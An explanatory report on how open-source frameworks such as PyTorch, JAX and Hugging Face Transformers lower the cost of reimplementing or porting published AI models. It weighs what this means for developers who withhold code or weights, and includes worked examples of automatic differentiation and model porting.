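# Open-source deep learning frameworks and the falling cost of reimplementing published work

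## What a research result consists of and what can be withheld

In deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Almost everyone in the field uses a framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, which is a software library for writing neural networks, differentiating them and running them on accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The main frameworks are free and open source, so anyone may download, read and alter them. They have greatly reduced the work of reimplementing a method, which means writing new code for it from its description, without the original code.

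This matters for AI governance because developers sometimes withhold part of a result for fear of what others would do with it. If an outsider can rebuild the missing part in a few weeks, withholding it delays them by only those few weeks. The length of the delay depends on which part is missing and who is rebuilding it, so any estimate should specify both.

### Networks, training and weights

A neural network is a very long calculation built out of small, similar steps. Each step, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

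y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The offset b also counts as a weight. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The architecture specifies the number of layers, their width and how they connect. It fixes the form of the calculation but not the values of the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most of today's leading models share one kind of architecture, the transformer, whose "attention" steps let the network draw on the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

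Training fills in the blanks. A language model's basic exercise is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text that somebody has already written. The weights start out random and the predictions start out as junk. After each batch of predictions the program computes a loss L, a number that is high when the network gave the true next token a low probability, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

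w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Training a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The derivative ∂L/∂w is hard to compute because the program needs one for each of billions of weights. Frameworks compute these derivatives exactly through automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the program.

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has it can run the model without training it. A model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The code can be far smaller. In *microgpt*, the programmer Karpathy fits a tokenizer, automatic differentiation, a network like that of OpenAI's GPT-2, a training loop and the code that runs the trained model into 200 lines of plain Python with no other software. He writes that "everything else is just efficiency," but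 efficiency matters a great deal when a training run uses a thousand chips for two months.

### One model from idea to use

A laboratory developing a language model that can read whole books, for example, produces an artifact at each stage of the work. An artifact is anything a research project can release or withhold.

A research result begins with an idea. For example, someone suggests that most layers should attend only to nearby tokens while a few attend to the entire text, which would save a great deal of computation. An idea like that fits in one sentence, so a researcher can easily share it with someone outside the lab in conversation.

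The team then writes down the equations, the number of layers, the step size and how it changes over time, and the kinds of text to train on. The published paper is a tidied version of this description. It can leave out details, such as the rule for throwing out bad web pages, even if it gives every equation.

The next component is code, which includes separate programs for cleaning the text, defining and training the network, running the finished model (the inference code), and scoring it on tests. A developer can publish some of these programs and withhold the rest. Bengio and colleagues point out, for instance, that Meta supplies inference code with its Llama models but no training code.

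Staff also have to prepare the training data. They collect text, remove duplicates, filter the rest and decide the proportions of code, science and chat. Later training stages need different data, such as worked answers and pairs of answers labelled to show which is better.

Training turns all this into weights, usually in two phases. The first and longer phase, pre-training, produces a base model, which is trained on broad data and which others adapt to new purposes. The second, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions or reason step by step. The laboratory therefore has at least two sets of weights to release or withhold, plus the snapshots it saved during training. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, sorts every component into code, data or documentation, and classifies weights as data.

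Finally, the laboratory sells access to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's programs send requests and receive answers. The weights stay on the laboratory's own servers, but customers see the outputs and can use them to train another model, an established technique called distillation.

The Allen Institute for AI has made every stage of a real model of roughly this kind public. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, the training and data-cleaning code, the intermediate snapshots, the training logs and the final weights. *Olmo 3* reports that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This figure covers one run of the final recipe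 and excludes the research that went into finding it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Few developers release as much as the Allen Institute did. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) document another fully open model in *Apertus 1.5*. They observe that the most capable language models are available only through their owners' interfaces, and that even the strongest "open-weight" releases usually come without the data, code and recipes behind them. "Open" can therefore mean several things. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open.

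### Reimplementation, reproduction and port

Suppose the laboratory's paper reports that its model answers 71% of the questions on a reading test correctly. A doctoral student reads the paper, writes her own version of the model in PyTorch and trains it. This is a reimplementation, whatever the score. If her model scores about 71%, she also has a reproduction, which means obtaining the result a paper reports, by any method. If the score stays at 58%, she has not reproduced the result, and she may never find out whether the fault lies in her code or in the paper.

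A company, meanwhile, downloads the laboratory's own code and data, runs them and gets 71%. It has a reproduction with no reimplementation in it.

If the laboratory wrote its code in JAX and released the weights too, an engineer whose product runs on PyTorch can rewrite the network there, matching each layer so exactly that the original weights load and the same question gets the same answer. The result is a port, a version of an existing model rewritten for another framework or library and able to load the original weights. A port needs no training run. The engineer can also check the work by comparing the two versions layer by layer until they agree, whereas the student had only the number 71 to aim for.

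Usage in the literature is less consistent than this. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and complained of confused and incompatible uses of the same few words. They use "reproducibility" to mean that a different team gets the result with the authors' code and data, and "replicability" to mean that a different team gets it with different code, different data or both. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on a programme at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, uses "robust" for work that reimplements the code and keeps the same data. A "reproducibility rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers measured, because rerunning somebody's program is a very different job from rewriting it from a PDF.

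### Why people withhold things

Leaving artifacts out is ordinary. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had an AI agent check what came with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025. A third had code, data and weights. Another 44% lacked weights, so that a reader would have to train the model again, and 13% lacked code, so that a reader would have to write it. (The remaining tenth contained no experiments or depended on something out of reach.)

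Hardly anyone in the field considers such omissions scandalous. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that respondents preferred encouraging authors to share code, training data or the trained model to requiring it. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold material. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis of all 317 AI start-ups that had ever reached a valuation above a billion dollars. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, so even a description of the work may be missing. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where many such firms now publish. One researcher quoted by 许 explains that patents protect a drug company's published findings, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing an advance.

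Publication restraint means withholding or delaying part of a research result because releasing it could do harm. The usual worry is misuse. For example, a fraudster might run a released voice-cloning model, or someone might retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication for security reasons, and noted that results were then withheld mostly for intellectual property reasons. A year later, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but held back the full weights, the first famous case of withholding for security reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who see AI's power growing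 faster than people's ability to control it, which is a broader fear than misuse by outsiders.

A developer who wants to hold something back can still release part of the work. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) separates the decisions about what to release, when, and to whom. A laboratory might publish the paper now, share the code only with vetted colleagues, and reconsider every two months whether to release the weights.

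### Capable actors and everyone else

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, approach the question of whom withholding stops by considering who gains from publication. Groups that would have made the discovery anyway gain little, as do groups that cannot apply it. Most of the gain goes to groups in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", which can use the knowledge but could not find it alone.

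Different artifacts help different groups. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that highly capable groups could work out the code from the paper, so releasing the code mainly helps less capable ones. Releasing the weights helps those who could not pay for the training.

A capable actor is an organisation with the engineers, data and compute to train the particular kind of model in question. An institute that can raise $2.75 million is therefore a capable actor for a model like Olmo 3, but far from one for a system that costs a hundred times as much.

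Everyone else, including skilled people, depends on what others release. A good programmer with one graphics card can download weights, run them, adapt them and build a product or a scam on them, but has no prospect of producing such weights from a paper. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide this group further by skill. In their account, releasing finished software raises the risk from people with almost no technical skill, while releasing models, code and training data raises the risk from people who have some skill but no access to first-rate researchers.

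The two populations are connected, however, because if a capable actor rebuilds a withheld model and puts the weights online, anyone can get them. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn that publishing a method without code or tools often leads to further work that makes the method easier to use.

### The argument in premises

The case against withholding code or weights runs as follows:

1. The published paper describes the method well enough for a competent team to rebuild it.
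2. Frameworks make it cheap to turn that description into working code.
3. A capable actor has the data and compute to train the rebuilt model, and so to make weights of its own.
4. Therefore, once the description is public, withholding code or weights delays a capable actor little.

"Delay" here means lead time, the time between a developer's result and the first comparable result by someone else. Premise 3 is true by the definition of "capable actor". The open question is how many organisations fit that definition for a given model. If only two do, the conclusion is correct but not very interesting.

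The conclusion also leaves out less capable actors. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) records that critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 called it futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some states could do such research unaided, but they object to judging a release only by the most capable wrongdoers, because many others have less talent and less compute. Some people who accept that a technology will eventually spread still think a delay is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

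Efforts to rebuild methods from their papers test premise 1, as does AlphaFold 3, a predictor of biological molecules that Google DeepMind first published without its code. Premise 1 does not hold for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, since no paper explained the method, so attempts to rebuild it show how far outsiders get without one. Premise 2 is tested by the history of the frameworks, the speed at which volunteers and companies port new architectures to Hugging Face Transformers, a shared library of models, and the success of AI agents at coding a method from its paper. GPT-3 and the image generators DALL-E and Imagen mainly test premise 3, because their developers kept the weights and outsiders had to find the compute and data to train their own models. GPT-2 tests all three premises, because OpenAI published the paper while withholding the largest model, and other people set about building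 their own.

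## What Theano, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX automated

In 2005, anyone who wanted to train a new kind of network had to do a good deal of calculus first. Training needs the gradient, which is the list of derivatives ∂L/∂w of the loss L with respect to each weight w. Researchers usually worked out the formulas on paper, coded them and passed the result to a standard optimisation routine. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes this work as time-consuming and prone to error. Every change to the network meant deriving the gradient again, and mistakes were hard to notice because a network with a slightly wrong gradient often still learns, though less well.

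The frameworks also automated hardware-specific work. A GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of accelerator) runs thousands of small calculations at once, but each operation requires a kernel, a short program that divides the operation among the chip's threads. Good kernels are hard to write. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) reprints a benchmark in which one training step of an image network took 324 milliseconds in Caffe, an early framework with fairly simple kernels, and 81 milliseconds in Google's TensorFlow on the same model of card. TensorFlow was faster because it called cuDNN, Nvidia's library of kernels for neural networks.

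The researcher also had to write the training loop, which shuffles the examples, feeds them to the model in batches, updates the weights and periodically saves a copy of the weights in case the machine crashes. Frameworks gradually automated most of this work, and their designs differ a lot.

### Derivatives without the calculus

A program can estimate a derivative by raising one weight slightly, running the network again and measuring how much the loss changes. This takes at least one extra run per weight, so a model with 32 billion weights would need at least 32 billion extra runs for every training step. Computer algebra gives exact formulas, but careless use can make them exponentially longer than the original function.

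Automatic differentiation avoids both problems by applying the chain rule to one elementary operation at a time and storing numbers as it goes. Deep learning uses the reverse-mode version, which starts at the loss and works back towards the weights. An example is a network with one input x = 2, one hidden unit, and two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5. The hidden unit applies relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The target is 1, so the loss is L = (w₂ · relu(w₁x) − 1)².

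The forward pass computes the loss and keeps every intermediate value:

- z = w₁x = 3 × 2 = 6
- h = relu(z) = 6
- y = w₂h = 0.5 × 6 = 3
- L = (y − 1)² = 4

The backward pass then goes through the same operations in the opposite order:

- ∂L/∂y = 2(y − 1) = 4
- ∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂y × h = 4 × 6 = 24
- ∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂y × w₂ = 4 × 0.5 = 2
- ∂L/∂z = ∂L/∂h × 1 = 2, because relu has slope 1 for positive inputs
- ∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂z × x = 2 × 2 = 4

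With a step size of 0.01, w₁ falls to 2.96 and w₂ to 0.26. The output drops from 3 to about 1.54 and the loss from 4 to about 0.29.

The method is cheap because each line reuses the ones before it. The program computed ∂L/∂y once and used it for both weights, and in a deep network the same number would serve millions of them. Where one value feeds several later operations, the program adds up what comes back from each. Baydin and colleagues give the bound, which they credit to Griewank and Walther. If computing the loss takes ops(L) operations, then

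ops(∇L) ≤ c · ops(L), with c < 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

Computing a network's gradient never takes more than a small, fixed multiple of the computation needed to run the network, however large the network is. Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula from fluid thermodynamics with 50 variables. Estimating the gradient by trial took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula, while reverse mode took 1.96 times as long. Reverse mode needs extra memory, though, because the program has to store values like h = 6 until the backward pass uses them.

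Automatic differentiation was not new when the frameworks arrived. Linnainmaa described the reverse mode in 1970, and Speelpenning built the first truly automatic version in 1980. Yet Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, complained that people in machine learning made "scant use of available tools". The frameworks' main contribution was to combine this old method, fast kernels and a language that researchers already knew in one free download.

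### Theano and TensorFlow: first the graph, then the numbers

A laboratory at the University of Montreal began developing Theano in 2008. Its users wrote Python code that described a computation without running it. For the small network above, a user would declare symbols for x, w₁ and w₂, with no values attached, and write the loss as an expression in them. Theano turned this expression into a graph whose nodes were variables and operations. When the user asked for the gradient, Theano worked backwards from the loss, applied the derivative rule for each operation and added the resulting expressions to the same graph.

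A compiler then rewrote the graph. It simplified xy/y to x, replaced log(1 + x) with a version that stays accurate for small x, and merged chains of simple operations so that the machine ran through the data once instead of several times (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, *Theano*, 2016). Finally, it generated and compiled C++ code, or CUDA code for Nvidia's GPUs. Users could move a model from an ordinary processor to a GPU by changing one setting.

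The drawback was that Theano fixed the graph's shape before any data arrived. An ordinary Python loop could not run for a number of steps that depended on the data, so Theano had its own loop operation, called Scan. Compiling a graph with nested loops could take hours until the developers sped it up. The project was small by later standards, with about 38,000 downloads a month in 2016, and its development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023).

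TensorFlow keeps Theano's basic idea and adds support for running one model on many machines. Google released it as free software in November 2015, with a white paper by Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), *TensorFlow*. Some nodes in TensorFlow's graph hold the weights and can change them. The software assigns each operation to a device and cuts the graph wherever a value has to pass between devices. It inserts a matching pair of "send" and "receive" operations at each cut, so the user does not have to write any networking code.

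Google's reasons for replacing its previous system, DistBelief, are about the best record there is of what the older way of working cost. DistBelief kept the weights on dedicated machines, which could carry out the plain update w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w. Momentum, a popular refinement, also keeps a running "velocity" v for each weight:

v ← μv + ∂L/∂w, then w ← w − ηv

Here μ is a number slightly below 1. That is one extra line of algebra, but adding it to DistBelief required modifying the C++ code of those machines. Abadi and colleagues write that such changes were beyond most of the system's users, who worked at Google. In TensorFlow, the same people could write the update themselves from standard operations.

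### PyTorch and JAX: ordinary Python

A graph that exists before the numbers do is awkward to debug. The user's Python has finished by the time anything goes wrong, and a print statement shows a symbol instead of a value. PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in January 2017, computes each line as soon as Python reaches it and records the operation as it does so. The small network takes five lines:

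```python
w1 = torch.tensor(3.0, requires_grad=True)
w2 = torch.tensor(0.5, requires_grad=True)
loss = (w2 * torch.relu(w1 * 2) - 1) ** 2
loss.backward()
print(w1.grad, w2.grad)        # tensor(4.) tensor(24.)
```

The third line is the forward pass and the fourth is the backward pass. PyTorch builds a new record on every run, so the network can contain any loop or condition that Python allows. This approach is called "define-by-run". In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) credit it to earlier libraries, chiefly Chainer and DyNet. Torch, an older library in the Lua language, also ran each operation immediately. But its layers came with their own backward code and its core had no gradients for elementary operations, so a user with a really new layer had to derive the gradients by hand.

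Define-by-run gave researchers code they could read and debug with little loss of speed, although many people had expected Python to make it slow. Python only has to queue operations, which the GPU executes while Python queues more. In a standard image network, the GPU's work took about three times as long as the queueing, so the GPU was rarely idle. On six benchmark models, Paszke and colleagues measured PyTorch's speed as within 17% of the fastest framework's. They attribute the small gap to the frameworks all using the same Nvidia libraries for most of the arithmetic. TensorFlow switched to immediate execution by default in 2019.

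JAX, also from Google, treats differentiation as something one does to a function. Frostig, Johnson and Leary (2018), in *Compiling machine learning programs via high-level tracing*, describe a tool that watches a Python function run, records its operations and passes them to XLA, Google's compiler for accelerators. The user works with three main transformations. `grad` takes a function and returns another function that computes its gradient, `vmap` turns a function of one example into a function of a whole batch, and `jit` compiles. They can be nested:

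```python
def loss(w, x, target):
    return (w[1] * jax.nn.relu(w[0] * x) - target) ** 2

w = jnp.array([3.0, 0.5])
jax.grad(loss)(w, 2.0, 1.0)                       # [4., 24.]
per_example = jax.jit(jax.vmap(jax.grad(loss), (None, 0, 0)))
```

The last line makes a compiled function that returns a separate gradient for every example in a batch. Doing this by hand would mean rewriting the whole backward pass with an extra dimension. Frostig, Maclaurin and colleagues introduce the library with almost the same line in *Accelerated machine-learning research via composable function transformations in Python*.

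JAX's `jit` regains some of Theano's speed but also brings back some of its restrictions, because it records the function once and then reuses the recording. According to TheCoatlessProfessor's *jax cheatsheet*, the function therefore has to be "pure" (its result may depend only on its inputs, and it may change nothing else), and it cannot use an ordinary Python `if` on the values in an array.

### An attention layer in ten lines

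The transformer's attention step is a fair test of how short the path from paper to code has become. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all lists of d numbers. The layer compares every query with every key and mixes the values accordingly. In a paper this is one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In current PyTorch, a version with a single set of queries looks like this:

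```python
class Attention(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, d):
        super().__init__()
        self.q, self.k, self.v = nn.Linear(d, d), nn.Linear(d, d), nn.Linear(d, d)
    def forward(self, x):                          # x: batch, tokens, d
        q, k, v = self.q(x), self.k(x), self.v(x)
        scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / math.sqrt(x.shape[-1])
        future = torch.ones_like(scores, dtype=torch.bool).triu(1)
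        weights = scores.masked_fill(future, -math.inf).softmax(dim=-1)
        return weights @ v
```

The line that begins `scores` computes the part of the formula inside the brackets. The next line marks the tokens that come later in the text, and the one after hides them, because a model learning to predict the next token must not see that token. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. None of these lines computes a derivative or manages a GPU. PyTorch also has a built-in function, `scaled_dot_product_attention`, which replaces the last four lines and runs a faster kernel.

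An individual could not easily replace the frameworks' kernels, memory management or code for spreading a model over many chips. These parts are why most of PyTorch is written in C++. Automatic differentiation deserves less of the credit because it is easier to write. Karpathy's 200-line program includes its own version in plain Python, so someone who knows the method can write one in an afternoon.

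### Models too large for one chip

A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes of memory when it is only running. Training it with a common recipe takes 512 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per weight, plus space for the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. Of the 16 bytes, 2 hold the weight, 2 hold its derivative and 12 are for the optimiser, the part of the program that decides the size of each update. The optimiser keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages.

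Al-Rfou and colleagues already distinguish two basic ways to divide the work in Theano. In data parallelism, every chip has a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the chips then combine their gradients. In model parallelism, each chip holds a piece of the model. Plain data parallelism is simple, but it fails here because no chip can hold a full copy.

PyTorch's FSDP (fully sharded data parallel) avoids this by giving each chip only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser data. Just before a layer runs, the chips exchange their slices of its weights so that each briefly holds the whole layer, then discard the slices they received. The backward pass repeats this exchange and also sends each chip the part of the gradient for its slice. Spread over 1,024 chips, the 512 gigabytes come to half a gigabyte each, but the chips spend much more time communicating.

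Microsoft's DeepSpeed uses the same principle, under the name ZeRO, and lets the user choose whether to slice the optimiser data alone, the derivatives too, or everything. It can also store data in a server's ordinary memory. Nvidia's Megatron splits the individual matrix multiplications inside a layer, so that several chips compute parts of the same layer at once. It can also place successive layers on different chips and pass batches from one chip to the next. Large training runs often combine these methods. In JAX, the compiler does much of the dividing. *JAX* (Bradbury, Frostig and colleagues, 2018) describes a mode in which people program as if for a single global machine.

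All of these libraries are free. Ten years ago, an outside group that wanted to train a model of this size would have had to build something like them first, and very few groups could have. Large training runs are still hard. Machines fail during long jobs, fast connections between chips matter as much as fast chips, and splitting the model badly can leave expensive hardware idle. A capable group still needs engineers who have done such runs before, but it needs fewer of them.

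### Which frameworks papers use

PyTorch has become the dominant framework in research, though estimates of its share vary. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) repeats a count for 2023 in which PyTorch appeared in about 80% of the NeurIPS papers that named a framework. Meta puts PyTorch's share of AI research implementations at 70%, in a post that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. Meta has an interest in reporting a high number, but its figure is the lower of the two. PyTorch's share is higher still in competitions. It was used in 96% of the winning deep learning entries of 2022, up from 77% a year earlier, according to hcarlens, who runs a site that tracks competitions.

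*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) examined 820 papers that released no code but named the software used to run their trained language models. Of these, 39% used Hugging Face Transformers, 18% used vLLM and 12% used their own PyTorch code. Transformers and vLLM also normally run on PyTorch.

Only 4.2% of the framework-based code released with machine learning papers in 2024 used JAX, according to *XStack* (2026). This figure probably understates JAX's importance, since it excludes code that laboratories keep private, and Google has been one of JAX's main users from the start.

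TensorFlow lost popularity in research well before it did elsewhere. Writing for Google in 2022, Moroney and Gordon celebrated TensorFlow's three million developers in *Bringing machine learning to every developer's toolbox* and promised continued investment in both TensorFlow and JAX. On Kaggle, a popular data science competition site, PyTorch overtook TensorFlow only in late 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025). In December 2025, the PyTorch Foundation reported that Hugging Face had announced that version 5 of its Transformers library moves fully to PyTorch by default. Many older products still run on TensorFlow, though few new papers need it.

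There is a gap in the figures for 2026 because many of the counts relied on Papers with Code, a free index that matched papers to their code. Meta owned the index and closed it without notice on July 24–25, 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026) by CodeSOTA, which hopes to replace it. The index had 9,327 leaderboards and nearly 80,000 links between papers and code. Copies survive, but they contain nothing added since the closure, according to Coursera's *Papers with Code*. Niels, of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been building a replacement in which AI agents read the papers and he checks the results.

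The near-monopoly of one framework helps people who rebuild published work, because they can use it to read, run and borrow from most of the code that researchers release. Converting code from another framework used to take a lot of work. PyTorch models are objects that hold their weights, while JAX models are functions that receive them, so moving between the two means reorganising the program. This is getting easier too. *XStack* gave AI agents working PyTorch repositories and a bare machine with TPUs, Google's own accelerators, and asked for JAX versions that reached the published results. The best agent succeeded on 15 of 20 tasks, and others did much less well. All the agents had the original code, which a person working from a paper does not.

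### Data, compute and missing details

A doctoral student and a large company can download the same PyTorch, but it doesn't include the filtered text or the cluster needed to train a model like Olmo 3. Better kernels use each chip more efficiently, which makes a given training run somewhat cheaper, but most of the cost of training a large model is still hardware and electricity.

Frameworks also cannot supply details that the author left out. If w₁ in the small network above starts at −3 instead of 3, then z = −6, relu returns 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Relu's output and slope are both zero for negative inputs, so both derivatives are zero and neither weight ever changes. PyTorch raises no error, because the derivatives are correct. If the paper never gave the starting values, the student sees a network that does not learn and has to guess why. Frameworks choose starting values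 by default, but PyTorch and Keras, another popular library, draw the weights of the same simple layer from different random distributions. A reader who relies on one library's defaults will therefore use a different distribution from an author who relied on the other's, even if neither thought about starting values.

The missing details can include the choice of software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* examined 2,257 papers without code, and only 36% of them named the program that ran the model. Released code can be incomplete too. Among 6,098 GitHub repositories, about 63% listed the other software they depended on, and 460 had been deleted, were empty or contained only documentation.

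## How Hugging Face Transformers gets new architectures running in days

In the autumn of 2018, Google published BERT, a language model that beat earlier systems on many reading tests, and released its weights and TensorFlow code. Researchers using PyTorch could read the code but couldn't load the weights into their own programs. In November, within weeks of the code's release, Hugging Face, then a small company in Brooklyn, released a PyTorch port that could load them. Hugging Face didn't need Google's help because Google had already published everything a port requires.

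The company kept adding models, and the package grew into the Transformers library. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version with a dozen or so architectures, most of which ran in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. The library had 40 architectures in November 2020 and more than 400 in December 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), which puts the pace at one to three new models a week. Many people work on ports at once, so this pace doesn't show how long one port takes.

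### The parts of a port

An engineer porting a model to Transformers usually begins with the configuration, a small class that holds the architecture's settings, such as the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size. The configuration can describe fairly unusual designs. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model in which layers that attend only to nearby tokens alternate with layers that attend to the whole text. Its configuration just lists the type of each layer in order.

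The model file contains the whole network, in PyTorch code much like the ten-line attention layer above. Wolf and colleagues divide this code into a base network, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and interchangeable "heads", which turn those numbers into an answer, such as the next token or a label for the whole text.

The tokenizer converts text into whole numbers, one per token, and it has to use the same numbering as in training. If the port gives "cat" the number that originally stood for "car", the program runs without an error, but the model receives "car" instead of "cat".

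The engineer then loads the developer's weights into the port. The developer's file contains thousands of matrices whose names and layouts rarely match the port's, so the engineer writes a conversion script that renames each matrix and rearranges it where necessary. For BERT, the script has to swap the rows and columns of each layer's matrices, because TensorFlow stores a layer's weights with one row per input and PyTorch stores them with one row per output. PyTorch raises an error if a matrix has the wrong shape, which catches most missed swaps. But BERT's attention matrices are square (768 by 768 in the smaller version), so they load even if the engineer forgets to swap them, and the model then produces nonsense.

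Some rearrangements are less obvious. Meta's original Llama code encodes a token's position by rotating neighbouring pairs of numbers in its query and key vectors. The Transformers version pairs each number in the first half of a vector with its counterpart in the second half. Both methods work, but the same weights give different results in each, so the Llama conversion script also reorders the rows of the query and key matrices.

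The engineer uploads the converted files to the Hub, Hugging Face's site for sharing models and data. After that, a user needs one line to load the model:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("organisation/model-name")
```

`AutoModelForCausalLM`, one of the library's "Auto" classes, downloads the model's configuration, reads the architecture's name from it, selects the matching model class and loads the weights. To try a different language model, the user changes the model name in quotation marks.

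### Comparing the outputs

To test the port, the engineer gives the same tokens to the original program and to the new one:

```python
ids = torch.tensor([[101, 7592, 2088, 102]])     # "hello world" for BERT
with torch.no_grad():
    expected = original(ids)
    actual = port(ids)
torch.testing.assert_close(actual, expected, atol=1e-3, rtol=0)
```

The outputs won't match to the last digit. Computers round after every operation, so the order of operations matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs may add the same products in different orders, and the rounding differences build up over dozens of layers. The test therefore allows a tolerance of 0.001. Most real mistakes cause a much larger difference.

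Testing a single input can still miss a mistake in the port. In the small network from the previous section, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and the hidden unit applies relu. Suppose the port mistakenly applies GELU, the smoothed version of relu that BERT uses. For x = 2, the two outputs differ by about three billionths, because the functions are almost identical for large positive numbers. For x = 0.2, the original gives 0.30 and the port gives 0.22. Engineers therefore test several inputs, preferably including some unusual ones.

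When the new model's outputs differ from the original's, the engineer can find the source with a Hugging Face tool that runs the model once and records every component's inputs and outputs. The engineer compares this record with the same values from the original program. If a layer receives matching inputs but produces a different output, the mistake is in that layer or its weights. Being able to find mistakes by checking down a list is a large part of why ports are quick.

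A person who has only the paper can't do any of this. She has no trained weights to load, so there are no outputs hers should match yet. She can still count the weights and compare the total with the paper's. She can also check the starting loss. An untrained model should give every token roughly equal probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the loss should start near ln 50,000, or 10.8. If she forgets to hide the later tokens, the loss will soon fall suspiciously low. But her code could pass all of these checks and still use the wrong step size or badly filtered training texts.

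The real test of a reimplementation is the trained model's score, which an engineer gets only after paying for the whole training run. She can train a much smaller version first, but then she needs a published result for a model of that size to compare against.

A successful port shows only that the code for running the model is right. It doesn't test the optimiser, the data or the training schedule, so someone can port Llama perfectly without knowing how to train a similar model.

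If a developer publishes a small model and withholds a larger one with the same architecture, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, outsiders can check their code against the small model's weights. They can then enlarge the network by changing a few numbers in its configuration. They still have to train the larger model, but they can be much more confident in the code than if they had only the paper.

### One file per model

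Programmers normally try to write each piece of logic once and reuse it, but Transformers contributors copied it instead. Hugging Face's 2022 defence of the practice, *Don't Repeat Yourself*, reports more than 50 near-identical copies of the attention code. The company wanted each model to have one file that a reader could follow from top to bottom. A researcher can try a change to Llama in that model's file without learning how the rest of the library works or breaking BERT.

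The drawback was that the model files grew by about 362 lines a day, and contributors had to submit hundreds of lines that somebody else had already written. Hugging Face now lets them write a short "modular" file with only the differences between the new model and existing ones. The file for GLM, a Chinese language model, takes its attention layer from Llama but redefines one matrix to have no offsets, and it takes another component from Microsoft's Phi-3 unchanged. A program then expands each modular file into a full model file, so users still get everything in one place. Growth in the code that people maintain by hand fell to about 25 lines a day.

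Modular files also show roughly how much of a new architecture is new, which is often very little. This helps people who work from papers as well as those who port released weights. If a paper describes Llama with a different attention layer, a reader can take the rest of the network from the library and check only the new layer, because other people have already tested the rest against Meta's weights.

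The savings are smaller for unfamiliar designs. Many text models in the library reuse code from Llama, but models that combine images and text have no comparable common source, and many of them still have no modular file. Mamba, an architecture without attention, needed its own code, which later models could then reuse. Hugging Face is also building software that identifies which existing model a new one most resembles and drafts the port automatically. It should work best for models that closely resemble existing ones, which are already the easiest to port.

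### Other programs and release-day support

Companies that serve a model to thousands of users generally run it in an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, a program that schedules many requests at once and uses the chips efficiently. Each engine's developers used to write their own version of each architecture, so a new model needed several ports before people could use it widely. Now the engines can also take the model definition from Transformers.

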